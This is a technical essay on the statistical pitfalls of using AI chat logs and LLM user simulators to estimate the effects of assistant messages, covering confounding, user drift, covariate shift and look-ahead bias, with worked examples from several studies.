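The difference is zero if receiving the message reveals nothing about the user beyond what the history does. To get a bias, the paper assumes that P(A | H, U) differs from P(A | H). But it earlier defines the AI's policy as a rule that draws each message from probabilities based on the history, which makes the two probabilities equal. The assumption and the definition can both hold only if the researcher's history leaves out something the AI used.

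The history must include whatever the assistant responded to, but not everything that matters about the user. Fresh and Shin also worry that a transcript may not capture things like a person's changing beliefs or level of engagement, but it doesn't have to.

Their proposal for experiments supports this reading. They suggest that researchers pick a point in the conversation and draw the next message at random, with probabilities that may depend on the history. They accept that this makes the message ignorable "by design". An assistant that samples its words from π(A | H) does the same thing at every turn, although its probabilities are uneven and nobody chose them for an experiment.

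Proposition 1 is still a useful warning against comparisons that pool different histories. Suppose that, in the comfort example, every distressed user had written "I've been crying all day", and the assistant had responded to that remark. Comparing everyone who got comfort with everyone who didn't would still show a 20-point drop in continuation. A predictor that used the remark could find the correct 10-point increase from the same log.

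Their doubts are also justified when the other speaker is human. A support agent, for example, can hear that a caller is close to tears, which the transcript may not show. People also carry tiredness or new ideas from one conversation to the next, as Fresh and Shin note. The derivation therefore doesn't apply to a predictor trained on transcripts of human therapists or canvassers, even if it conditions on the whole conversation.

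### What a complete log has to contain

An AI log passes a simple test of completeness if someone could use it to rerun the logged assistant and get the same probabilities for its next message. This often requires more than the visible conversation, such as the model's name and settings, its hidden instructions, any memories or files it used, and the results of its web searches. The predictor must receive this material too, even if the user never saw it. The company that runs an assistant can save all of it, but an outside researcher usually can't.

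Some information can be missing from the transcript without causing confounding. If a company assigns one of two sets of instructions by coin toss, the assignment is just another source of randomness. Instructions that are the same for everyone are part of the policy and cannot confound anything. But when the missing information is related to the users, the predicted reply can differ from the reply the AI's message would cause.

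Chu and colleagues analysed donated transcripts from Character.AI, a service where people chat with characters that they or other users created. The transcripts did not include the instructions behind the characters, so the results from the 98 Character.AI conversations average over many personas. Someone who sets up a strict coach will get blunt messages and probably wants them. A predictor trained on such transcripts could overestimate how well other people would take the same bluntness.

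*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from data donated by ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request, and 52% contained psychological information. One recorded a fear of failure, especially over big career decisions. If ChatGPT gives that user cautious advice about a job offer and the user then hesitates, the fear may explain both the advice and the hesitation. Conditioning on a transcript that omits the memory would therefore make cautious advice look more discouraging than it is.

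OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a new memory system, shows how ChatGPT answers the same message with and without memory. Asked about flash equipment for "my underwater photography setup", ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it recommends a product that fits the user's camera and housing. In a log that omits the memories, the specific answers would appear mainly in conversations with people who had discussed their equipment before, and those people would probably write more expert replies whichever answer they got. An uploaded file can cause the same problem if the log keeps the conversation but not the file.

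Researchers often cut or summarise long conversations to fit a model's input or to find similar cases. Suppose a user mentions being a nurse in the first message, and the assistant uses clinical terms 20 turns later. If the predictor's input includes only the last ten turns, researchers may attribute the user's well-informed reply to the clinical terms rather than to the user's training. Cutting the history is safe if the assistant's input was also limited to those ten turns, because the predictor then has everything the assistant used.

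Fresh and Shin show that a summary of the history is enough if it captures everything that affects both the next message and the outcome. A civility score would rarely capture all of that, because two conversations with the same score can differ in topic or urgency, and the assistant can respond to those differences.

Language models learn from web text before they learn from conversations with an assistant. Ortega and colleagues point out that the people who wrote that text had intentions, feelings and knowledge that the text doesn't record. On a medical forum, a doctor who has seen a photograph of a wound might write that it looks infected, and the patient might answer that it has been hot for days. A model trained on such exchanges could predict the same answer when an assistant that hasn't seen a photograph makes the same remark.

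More training can remove this error. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes training a model first on plentiful data, to learn grammar and the structure of a task, and then on data from the right distribution, to remove the delusion. For a next-message predictor, the right data would be complete logs from an AI assistant. Naous and colleagues did roughly this with UserLM, training Llama 3 models on WildChat.

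WildChat may be closer to complete than most public collections. Yan and colleagues describe how people used ChatGPT through a research gateway that gave them free access in return for permission to share the logs. Conversations there probably didn't draw on saved memories or custom instructions. But UserLM was also trained on intents based on whole conversations, and information from later turns can break the equality even when the log is complete. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that leaving out such labels avoids this bias.

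Filtering conversations by what happened after a message can distort the message's apparent effect, even if nothing influenced both the message and the reply. Suppose an assistant chooses between a long and a short answer by coin toss, and 60% of users are satisfied with the long one and 40% with the short one. Users then share half of the conversations that satisfied them and a tenth of the others. In the shared conversations, about 88% of users who got the long answer are satisfied, compared with 77% of those who got the short one. The apparent effect is therefore about 11 points instead of 20.

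Ordinary data cleaning can cause the same problem. Chu and colleagues kept 145 of 553 donated transcripts after removing some role play and conversations too short to be meaningful. That was reasonable for describing how the chatbots behave, but it would be risky for estimating effects, because a message that makes people leave can make the conversation short enough to be removed.

Namkoong and colleagues show that if a hidden factor can affect every decision, even slight confounding at each step can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of steps. A memory missing from the transcript could affect every message in this way, so even a small effect on each message could matter a lot in a long conversation. The researchers obtained more useful limits on the error when the hidden factor affected only one decision, such as whether to give a patient antibiotics on arrival at hospital.

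### Messages the log never shows

A log can satisfy sequential ignorability and still lack overlap, and the equality applies only to messages the policy could send. In the prize puzzle, even if the records included the prize's location, they would never show anyone opening the wrong box, because the expert never does. Ortega and colleagues could calculate the answer of one half because they knew the rules of the game.

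Language models that sample their words give some probability to almost any message, so overlap may hold in theory. In practice, a message with a one-in-a-billion chance of being sampled won't appear in the log. Fresh and Shin give the example of someone who keeps expressing distrust of elections to a chatbot that always answers politely. Nobody can learn from that chatbot's logs how a rude answer would have affected the person.

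Comparing different messages sent after the same history is harder in long conversations, because after a few turns almost every history is unique. The log then contains only one message and one reply for each history, so a predictor has to use similar conversations to estimate how the user would have replied to a different message. If the assistant sent different messages in those conversations because of differences the predictor doesn't account for, the comparison is between users whose histories differ in ways that may also affect their replies.

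Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves that good coverage of individual actions may not be enough to evaluate a whole policy. The proof uses two models of a task with at most two hidden states at each step and three possible actions. The logging policy tries all the relevant actions often enough, and the analyst knows that one of the two models is correct. Even so, the number of logged episodes needed to estimate a new policy's value to within one eighth grows in proportion to (3/2)^T, where T is the number of steps. A 40-step task needs about 3,300 times as many episodes as a 20-step task.

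This is a worst case, and evaluating a policy over many steps is harder than estimating the effect of one message. Hu and Wager obtain a more encouraging result for systems where the starting state's influence fades quickly and the policy responds only to the current observation. The error then falls as a power of the amount of data, although more slowly than it could if the hidden state were visible.

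The equality also concerns the true distribution of replies, which a trained model only approximates. Log loss barely penalises a model for missing an effect, even when the log is complete. A model given all the right information can therefore still estimate a particular effect wrongly.

Confounding can return if the predictor uses the transcript imperfectly. Suppose a user writes at the start that they have been crying all day, and 30 turns later the assistant sends a comforting message because of this. If the predictor gives the early remark too little weight, it predicts much as if the remark were missing. The comforting message then becomes its main evidence that the user is distressed, so it will underestimate how much comfort helps, even though the remark is in the transcript.

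## Why do simulated users change when the assistant's message changes?

A log holds one reply from each user, but a user simulator lets a developer start the same conversation twice, once with each of two assistants, and compare the results. This appears to improve on a randomised experiment, which has to compare different people, but the simulated user may also differ between the two conversations. The user's description is only a few lines long, and a language model fills in everything else about the person from the text in its context. That text includes the assistant's message, so changing the message can also change the person being simulated.

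In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Victoria Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this user drift. They recommend treating experiments on simulated users as observational studies by default, even though the researcher assigns the treatments.

### Two health coaches

Their example is a test of two AI health coaches with a simulated user whose persona, or stated description, is a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses his exercise habits and physical condition in technical terms, and the other talks about physical activity more generally. To keep the conversation coherent, the model playing the user may portray a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the other. If the simulated user is happier with the general coach, that coach may be more helpful, or the model may have portrayed a man who is easier to please.

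Let L be the persona and X the full set of the user's attributes, stated or not. The attributes that L leaves out are the U of the earlier sections. A real experiment that gave coach A to 30-year-old men would measure this average of the outcome Y:

Σ_x E[Y | A, X = x] × P(X = x | L)

A simulation measures this one:

Σ_x E[Y | A, X = x] × P(X = x | A, L)

Here E[Y | A, X = x] is the average outcome for men with attributes x who get coach A. As with the comforting message, only the weights differ. The simulation's weights depend on how often the model plays each kind of man with that coach, so the averages can differ even if the model perfectly predicts how each kind of man would react.

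Suppose that half of 30-year-old men are athletes. The technical coach satisfies 55% of athletes and 75% of other men, and the general coach satisfies 50% and 70%, so the technical coach does five percentage points better in both groups. But the model simulates an athlete in 80% of its conversations with the technical coach and only 20% of those with the general coach.

| Who meets the coaches | Satisfied with technical coach | Satisfied with general coach | Difference |
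|---|---|---|---|
| Real men, weighted by P(X \| L) | 65% | 60% | +5 points |
| Simulated men, weighted by P(X \| A, L) | 59% | 66% | −7 points |

The simulation favours the worse coach. Lin and colleagues show that the true effect equals the observed effect minus the selection bias. The selection bias is how much the outcome changes when one mix of users replaces the other under the same treatment, averaged over both treatments. In this example, swapping the mix of men lowers satisfaction by 12 points with either coach, so the true effect is −7 − (−12) = 5 points.

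### Why random assignment doesn't help

In a real trial, a man is or isn't an athlete before a coin toss decides his coach, so the toss gives both coaches similar groups of men, even in ways nobody measured. In a simulation, only the persona exists before the toss. Random assignment balances the persona, which was already identical, but the model generates the rest of the man's traits after it receives the coach's message. As Lin and colleagues put it, this works against the arrow of time, because the message can change what was meant to be the user's starting point.

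The model learned to do this from its training text, where people's traits affect what they encounter. Someone discussing training zones with a coach is more likely than most people to be an athlete, so an athlete is a good guess for who would be in such a conversation. That guess is a mistake here, as in the puzzle of the prize and the frog, because the researcher picked the coach, and that choice is no evidence about the man.

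Some inferences about the user are not drift. If the simulated man mentions that he runs marathons, the model should treat him as a runner from then on. But over many conversations with the same persona, he should be a marathon runner equally often with both coaches.

Models also tend to simulate people as more consistent than they are. In the climate experiment that Li and Ji simulated with GPT-4o-mini, the correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11 among real respondents and 0.39 among simulated ones. If a simulator correlates traits too strongly, one clue in the assistant's message could change more of the simulated user's traits than it should.

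In principle, a predictor trained only on complete logs from an AI assistant would not drift for the messages those logs cover. Lin and colleagues tested general-purpose models with short personas, so it is unclear how much drift remains in simulators such as UserLM.

### Testing for drift with negative controls

Nobody can observe all the traits a model has filled in, so Lin and colleagues borrowed a check from epidemiology called a negative control. This is something the treatment should not affect, but which would show whether the groups differ in other ways. For example, a coach's vocabulary can't change a man's race, so if simulated men report different races after talking to different coaches, the model is simulating different people.

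They ran this check in three settings, always starting from a persona that gave only an age and a sex.

| Setting | What differed | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, a set of US opinion-poll questions | A leading statement for or against making border security a priority | Whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high priority |
| Book recommendations | An assistant that was positive or negative about a particular book | How likely the user is to read it |
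| Film recommendations | An assistant that was positive or negative about a particular film | How likely the user is to watch it |

The negative controls were citizenship, race, political party and political ideology. In the survey, Lin and colleagues added five questions about other political priorities, such as gun violence and climate change. In the book and film settings, they asked whether the user had already heard of the title. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so one answer could not influence another.

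Six models simulated the users: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. Most runs used 100 personas, with 30 trials of each persona under both treatments. The Gemini 3 Flash runs used only 10 personas, with five trials each, because of the computing cost.

To measure drift, they used the total variation distance (TVD) between the answers under the two treatments. If Z is the answer to a control question, then

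TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|

A TVD of 0 means the answers have the same distribution after both treatments, and a TVD of 1 means the two distributions do not overlap. If 60% of simulated users call themselves Republicans after one statement and 40% do after the other, and the rest call themselves Democrats, the TVD is 0.2.

Even if users did not drift at all, chance would keep the average measured TVD above zero. For a question with two equally likely answers, it would be about 0.10 with 30 trials per treatment and about 0.25 with five. The results for Gemini 3 Flash are therefore hard to compare with the others.

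### Smaller models did not consistently drift less

Lin and colleagues found that drift in the negative controls varied substantially across models and settings. In the survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, but the small Gemma-3-4B drifted much more. In the film setting, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B drifted very little.

Lin and colleagues suggest that better models may drift more because they are better at inferring what sort of person fits a conversation. As a rough test, they asked simulated users to repeat their stated attributes after the conversation about books. Gemma-4-31B repeated them most accurately, and the two models that barely drifted in the film setting repeated them least accurately. This fits the explanation, but the survey result for Gemma-3-4B does not. GPT-OSS-20B often refused to answer the control questions in some settings, and a simulated user who refuses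 under both treatments will appear unchanged.

Some of the controls are also imperfect. Talking about a book could affect whether someone claims to have heard of it, and a statement about immigration might change a real person's views on terrorism. Race and citizenship are better controls, but they can stay the same while more important traits drift. With books, some models gave nearly the same demographic answers across treatments, even though the estimated effect kept changing as the researchers added details to the persona.

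### Adding details to the persona

If the model is simulating different people under the two treatments, an obvious remedy is to specify more about each person. Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users for two more facts about themselves under both treatments. For each persona, they picked an answer at random from the combined trials, added it to the description, and restarted the experiment with the same longer persona for both treatments. They began with region, income, education, marital status and religion, then used 20 targeted questions. These included whether the user worked in an industry that often employs immigrants and which cable news network they watched for the survey, and favourite genres and whether the user read reviews for books and films.

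In the survey, drift eventually fell, but for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3, it first rose when the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, which are common details in personas. In ordinary statistics, too, adjusting for only some confounders can make a comparison worse, for example by removing one of two biases that had been cancelling each other out. Religious details reduced drift for many models, and the targeted questions reduced it further before it levelled off.

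The results were less consistent for books and films. Drift clearly fell for Gemma-4-31B in both settings and for the two Qwen3 models with films, but it hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects generally changed during the early rounds and then stabilized. This suggests that drift had been distorting the estimates, since extra details should make little difference to them if the two groups already match.

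Lin and colleagues caution that adding details to the prompt doesn't guarantee less bias, because writing an attribute into a prompt only approximates statistical conditioning and there are always other attributes that can vary. An estimate can therefore stop changing while some bias remains. Each added detail can also narrow the range of people the model simulates. In the survey, some characteristics of Gemma-4-31B's simulated population changed over the rounds, so the users in the two treatments may have become more like each other but less like the original population.

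More uniform answers could also explain some of the fall in TVD. If a longer persona makes users give the same answer 95% of the time, the TVD expected from chance drops from about 0.10 to about 0.04. Lin and colleagues' results show that the groups were better matched, but they did not compare the adjusted effects with those from an experiment on real people, so we can't tell whether the effects became more accurate.

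### Coca-Cola at different prices

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had already found a similar problem in simulated shopping. They asked GPT-4 to play a customer looking at a 12-pack of Coca-Cola and estimate the chance of buying it. Doubling the price from $2 to $4 did not change the answer.

They then repeated the exercise with popular products from 40 categories, from soup to batteries, at prices from 60% below to 60% above normal. The average price elasticity was about 0.14, so a 10% price rise would reduce purchases by only about 1.4%. Published estimates from real shops are typically between 1.8 and 3.

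Gui and Toubia asked the simulated customer about other prices and conditions. When they raised the price of Coca-Cola, the model also gave a higher price for Pepsi, and its answers about Coca-Cola's past price, its price in nearby shops and even the temperature outside changed too. The researchers had meant to change one price and keep everything else the same, but the model was describing a different shop, perhaps on a different day. Coca-Cola seems less expensive when Pepsi's price has also risen, which is probably why demand barely fell.

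In a version revised in 2025, Gui and Toubia compared simulations with an experiment in which about 1,000 people considered 40 products. This time, simulated purchases rose with price before they fell. Changing the price in the simulations also changed how long the product had left before it expired. If the model treats very cheap food as nearly out of date, that could explain why a price rise sometimes made it more attractive.

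Stating the competitors' prices made the original demand curve more realistic, but other details made the results worse. When the prompt described a customer who knew the products well and cared more about quality than price, average demand rose with price, even for basic groceries. In the later version, personas with 14 demographic details gave an average prediction error of 0.225, and adding a measure of how readily people spend money reduced it to 0.097. Gui and Toubia then added more traits, such as financial literacy and environmental attitudes, and the error rose to 0.203 when the persona had 25 details.

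Simulated users can also give too much weight to details in their prompts. When Gui and Toubia gave 500 simulated shoppers the price of a competing drink, demand for Coca-Cola changed in abrupt steps, although many real shoppers wouldn't know the other price or care about it. Similarly, if a persona for testing assistants mentions distrust of doctors, the simulated user may bring it up in every conversation about health.

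Their preferred remedy is to state in the prompt that the treatment is random. They call this "unblinding" because participants in an experiment usually don't know how it works. When the prompt explained that the store was running an experiment and drawing the price at random from a given range, the elasticity rose to 1.38. Competitors' prices became much less tied to the product's price, though some link remained. In the revised version, the improvement from unblinding ranged from 1% to more than 60%.

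Unblinding can cause problems of its own, though. Widening the range of possible prices in the prompt made the demand curve flatter, even over the same prices as before. Real shoppers who see a $5 price have no reason to care what the store might have charged someone else. The model's answers may have reflected the unusual sort of store that would run such an experiment. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that unblinding may improve the comparison between treatments but warns that it can change the psychological process the researcher wants to simulate. For instance, a simulated user who knows that a coin toss chose the health coach might trust the coach less, but real users wouldn't know about the coin toss.

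### Would richer personas or better models remove the problem?

Gui and Toubia give a short proof that better training data alone cannot solve this problem. If a researcher uses the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers, even a perfect model must get at least one wrong, because it has only one distribution of answers for that prompt. For example, a researcher might write a prompt in which a 30-year-old man talks to a technical coach. Without more information, the model cannot determine whether the researcher wants to know how satisfied the men who choose such coaches are, or how satisfied 30-year-old men in general would be if someone assigned them one.

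The proof shows that simulation needs a clear prompt, but it doesn't rule simulation out. If the prompt states that the assignment was random, a better model might keep the user fixed very well. GPT-4 managed this only partly in 2023, and all the models in these experiments are now well behind the frontier. But when the prompt is ambiguous, a model that is better at guessing who would be in a conversation may produce more drift.

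Even with richer personas, models fail to predict most of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured how well models predict the differences between a person's answers and the average answer to each question. In one collection of studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance in these differences with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than 4.4%. Randomness in people's answers doesn't fully account for these low figures, because in a related dataset about 61% of the variance persisted when the same people answered again some weeks later. Fine-tuning on human answers made the spread of simulated answers more realistic, but both fine-tuned models captured less of what was particular to each person's answers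 to specific questions.

The model therefore has to fill in most of what makes a person distinctive, even when the persona is long. This makes drift possible but does not prove that it happens. A simulator can be wrong about individuals and still get the average effect of a message right if its errors are the same under both treatments. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated versions of real people could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer personas improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers researchers needed.

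For estimating an effect, the important question is whether the errors differ between treatments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) defines the error ε as the simulated outcome minus the real one. Applied to two messages, this gives

estimated effect = true effect + (average ε after message 1 − average ε after message 2)

In the coaching example, the simulation is six points too low for the technical coach and six points too high for the general one. Together, these errors shift the comparison by 12 points and reverse the result. A developer who checked only the overall satisfaction rate would find no error, because the two errors cancel in the average. *Validating language models as study participants* points out that uneven errors can also arise when a model is more accurate about some kinds of people, or about situations that resemble its training data.

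Companies can use human data to correct a simulator's errors instead of trying to remove them with a better prompt. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) tests this approach on experiments from Upworthy, a news site. The raw simulated responses recovered only 39% of the effect on real people, but a correction learned from human responses recovered the rest. The correction assumes that, after accounting for users' recorded characteristics, a given simulated score corresponds to the same human score whichever treatment produced it. User drift can break that assumption, because a score of 60% from simulated athletes may correspond to a different human score than 60% from less active men. Persson and colleagues offer a test of the assumption, but the test needs human outcomes, which a developer does not yet have for a new message.

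## What happens when a new assistant replaces the one that produced the logs?

Developers usually want a user simulator to test an assistant that nobody has used yet. The simulator is trained on conversations with an older assistant, and the switch can cause errors even if the logs are complete and the simulated users do not drift. People may end up in situations that were rare in the old logs, even though they react to those situations as they always would have. The simulator may have learned the old assistant's habits and reproduce them as if they were facts about users. People may also start writing differently as they get used to the new assistant.

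### The same users in new situations

When someone talks to an assistant with policy π, the probability of the whole conversation is a product with two terms for each turn t:

P(conversation) = P(opening message) × Π_t π(A_t | H_t) × P(R_t | H_t, A_t)

Π_t is the product over turns. A new assistant changes π. If users respond by the same rule as before, P(R | H, A) stays the same, and a predictor that matched this rule exactly for every history would work with any assistant. But real predictors are more accurate after some histories than others, and the assistant affects how often each history comes up.

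Suppose a predictor estimates how likely users are to give up. Its estimates are off by one percentage point after common histories and by 20 points after rare ones, such as those where the assistant has just asked three questions in a row. The new assistant asks a lot of questions, which the old one seldom did.

| Assistant | Common histories | Rare histories | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 points |
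| New | 40% | 60% | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 20 = 12.4 points |

The predictor and the users are the same in both rows, and a held-out test from the old logs would show only the 1.95. If the predictor always underestimates how many people give up, a comparison of the two assistants will be biased toward the new one by about 10 points.

Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. More data can help if the old assistant sometimes produced the rare histories, since 5% of a million logged turns is 50,000 examples. But if the old assistant never asked three questions in a row, a bigger log won't help. A simulator can also make the problem worse by writing odd replies that lead to even less familiar histories.

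### Training on a good shop assistant, testing on a bad one

The obvious way to find out how a simulator handles a new assistant is to train it on conversations with one assistant and test it on another that real people have also used. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) did this with online clothes shopping. The researchers paid 897 people to look for items such as shoes and coats with a chatbot, and collected 4,146 conversations. They randomly assigned about 80% of the tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, focused on minor details and searched the catalogue with incomplete product information.

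After each conversation, people went back over it and reported how they had felt at each turn. On average, they reported more frustration with the bad assistant than with the good one (0.16 compared with 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 compared with 0.38).

The researchers then built simulators from the good assistant's conversations alone and had them talk to the bad one. One was a fine-tuned next-message predictor, and another was a general model given the three most similar real conversations as examples at each turn. Both showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers had. They came closer to the human results than a model given only a written prompt. The simulator that used examples also adapted fairly well when its examples came from the bad assistant's conversations and it talked to the good one.

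This result is encouraging for next-message predictors, because the fine-tuned predictor's training data contained no bad assistants. It also shows that sounding human is different from reacting like a human. A classifier trained to spot simulated conversations gave the simulators' output an average probability of only 0.4% of being human, yet the simulators' reactions changed in the right direction.

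Getting the direction right is easier than getting the size right, though. Meshi and colleagues used a language model to judge the simulated users' feelings, and its judgments exaggerated the gap between the two assistants compared with people's own reports. They also tested only one contrast, between a competent assistant and an obviously poor one, whereas developers more often compare two decent assistants with different styles.

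### Labels taken from finished conversations

Many developers want to choose what kind of user the simulator plays, for example to see how an assistant handles someone who gets frustrated while booking a flight. A common method is to have a language model read each finished conversation in the log and write a label for it, such as "frustrated user". The simulator then learns to predict the user's messages with the label in its prompt.

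Tennenholtz and colleagues show that the label can record frustration that the old assistant caused by giving unhelpful answers. When a developer uses the same label to test a much better assistant, the simulated user gets angry at good answers. This is called look-ahead bias because the label contains information from later parts of the conversation, including what the old assistant did there.

With enough training, a labelled simulator matches the replies in old conversations that received the same label. Bayes' rule splits their frequency into two factors:

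P_old(R | H, A, label) = P(R | H, A) × P_old(label | H, A, R) / P_old(label | H, A)

The first factor is how users respond. The fraction raises the probability of replies that tended to lead to the label in the old logs and lowers the probability of the rest. Where a reply led depended partly on what the old assistant said next, so the way simulated users respond now depends partly on the old assistant's policy.

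A shopping example from the paper shows the damage. A customer makes a vague request, the assistant recommends one of two items, and the customer buys it or leaves. Customers buy the better item 80% of the time when the assistant recommends it, and the worse one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each item equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a sale. The labels are "buys" and "leaves".

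Now a developer tests a new assistant that always recommends the better item. Real sales would rise to 80%. But the simulator still gets the label "buys" in half of its conversations, as in the old logs, and a simulated customer with that label always buys, so simulated sales stay at 50%. They would also stay at 50% for an assistant that always recommended the worse item, although real sales would fall to 20%.

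Theorem 1 in the paper gives the general size of this error. For any conversation,

simulated probability / true probability = average over labels of Π_t P_old(label | H_t) / P_old(label | H_t, A_t)

The average is over the labels the annotator might give that conversation. For a sale of the better item, the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which turns 80% into 50%. For a sale of the worse item, it is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which turns 20% into 50%.

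The new assistant's policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bias exists even when the simulator is paired with the old assistant. Simulated users buy each item 50% of the time, and since the old assistant recommended both equally, the total of 50% is correct. A developer who checked total sales would find no problem, even though the effect of recommending the better item is zero in the simulation and 60 percentage points in reality.

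### How the errors multiply over a long conversation

Theorem 2 covers what happens over many turns when a new assistant replaces the old one. In another of the paper's examples, half of users make an easy request and half make a hard one. The old assistant succeeded with every easy request and half of the hard ones. The new, stricter assistant succeeds with half of the easy requests and a tenth of the hard ones.

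Two-thirds of the old assistant's successful conversations began with an easy request, so a simulator given the label "success" starts with one two-thirds of the time. For the new assistant's successes, the correct share would be five-sixths. The ratio of the true probability to the simulated one is therefore 1.25 for easy requests and 0.5 for hard ones, and its variance over simulated conversations is 0.125.

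The ratio for a longer conversation is the product of one such ratio per turn. If the variance at every turn is at least η, the variance of the product after T turns is at least (1 + η)^T − 1. With η = 0.125, this lower bound is 0.8 after five turns, 2.2 after ten and 9.5 after 20. The simulation then hardly ever produces some conversations that would be common with the new assistant, and it produces many that would be rare. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this controllability collapse.

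The minimum η is an assumption. A change of policy does not guarantee it, although the paper argues that it does. A new assistant that differs from the old one only in its first message would cause no further mismatch after that message, because everything later works as before. A new policy may also change only things that have nothing to do with the label.

Both theorems concern simulators with labels that depend on the assistant's messages. An ordinary next-message predictor uses only the history and the latest message, so it avoids the error these labels cause. It can still be inaccurate after unfamiliar histories or reproduce confounding. UserLM is somewhere in between. Its "intents" come from whole conversations, but an intent does little harm if it only describes a goal the user had from the start. It would leak information about the old assistant if it included a request the user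 made only because of something the assistant suggested.

### Tests on WildChat

Tennenholtz and colleagues first tested for look-ahead bias without changing the assistant. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 models on WildChat to simulate users, and had them talk to another model trained to imitate WildChat's assistant replies. One simulator had no label. Another was given a "scenario", a description of the conversation that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote after reading all of it. A third wrote a short note about the user's mood, mental effort and intentions before each message, based only on the conversation so far.

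| | Turns | Words per turn | Conversations with gradual refinement | Conversations with highly detailed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4.31 | 113.3 | 48.4% | 11.5% |
| No label | 3.55 | 85.6 | 32.3% | 11.3% |
| Scenario label | 7.37 | 81.4 | 28.7% | 24.5% |
| Turn-by-turn notes | 4.78 | 109.5 | 30.2% | 21.1% |

The simulator with the scenario label kept conversations going for much too long. It was also twice as likely as real users to make very detailed requests, as expected if it already had information that a real user would reveal later. In a repeat of the test with open-weight Qwen3 models, the scenario label again made conversations too long, at 6.92 turns.

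The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that turn-by-turn notes resolve these distortions. The notes brought length and wording close to the human figures, but detailed requests were still almost twice as common as among real users. All three simulators, including the one with no label, refined their requests too rarely, so look-ahead bias can't be the main reason.

### Tests on an unfamiliar shop assistant

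To test a change of assistant, the researchers extended the shopping dataset to create ConvApparel-V2, which adds ten footwear assistants with distinct personalities. They trained simulators on conversations with nine assistants and tested them on four others, which real shoppers had also used. One of the four, the "Efficient Matchmaker", had instructions to skip all pleasantries and use no more than 40 words. Another, the "Domain Expert", gave dry technical explanations of materials and arch support.

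Each of the four simulators had either a label from the whole conversation or turn-by-turn notes. Two also received the instructions given to the assistant they were talking to.

| | Words per turn, terse assistant | Negative sentiment, terse assistant | Words per turn, expert | Negative sentiment, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 11.7 | 11.9% | 12.0 | 13.4% |
| Whole-conversation label | 25.4 | 26.8% | 8.8 | 18.0% |
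| Label and assistant's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% | 10.5 | 15.1% |
| Turn-by-turn notes | 14.1 | 18.2% | 11.2 | 14.5% |
| Notes and assistant's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2% | 12.1 | 13.6% |

Real shoppers wrote about the same amount to both assistants. The simulator with the standard label wrote almost three times as much to the terse assistant as to the expert. Its messages also expressed negative feelings in 27% of conversations with the terse assistant and 18% of those with the expert, so a developer would probably have concluded that terse replies annoy people. Real shoppers expressed negative feelings slightly less often with the terse assistant, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

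The researchers also measured how much the total number of words varied from one simulated user to another and divided this variance by the variance among real shoppers. A ratio of 1 means the two variances are equal.

| Simulator | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation label | 1.76 | 2.36 | 3.52 | 4.89 | 7.19 |
| Label and assistant's instructions | 1.28 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 2.14 |
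| Turn-by-turn notes | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| Notes and assistant's instructions | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

The steady rise in the first row is weaker evidence for the growth that Theorem 2 predicts than it seems. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, running from 0.34 to 3.00 for two turns and from 1.18 to 16.27 for six or more. The theorem is also about the ratio of true to simulated probabilities, and the number of words is only a rough proxy for that ratio.

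A more direct test used two classifiers, one trained on logs from the old assistants and one on logs from the new ones, to estimate how each reply changed the probability of the label. For the standard simulator, the estimated variance of the ratio rose from 0.24 after two turns to 5.14 after five, nearly tripling with each turn. For the best simulator, it rose from 0.02 to 0.05. The standard simulator's result is good evidence for the theorem. The comparison between the two simulators is less informative, because the best simulator's ratio is calculated from its turn-by-turn notes, for which the theory predicts no growth.

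None of the four simulators was a plain next-message predictor, so these tests can't show how much of the standard simulator's error came from the label and how much came from being tested on an unusually terse assistant for the first time.

### Three remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to describe only what was true of the user before the conversation, such as age, knowledge of the subject or original goal. The old assistant cannot have influenced these facts, so the ratio in Theorem 1 becomes exactly 1. However, the developer can no longer specify how the conversation ends, and such facts are hard to extract from a log. In the WildChat tests, Gemini wrote "cognitive profiles" meant to capture stable traits, but it still read the whole conversation. The profiles also recorded the user's tone, with options including "adversarial", and a user may well sound adversarial because of the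 assistant's answers. Conversations with these profiles averaged 5.19 turns, better than 7.37 but still too long.

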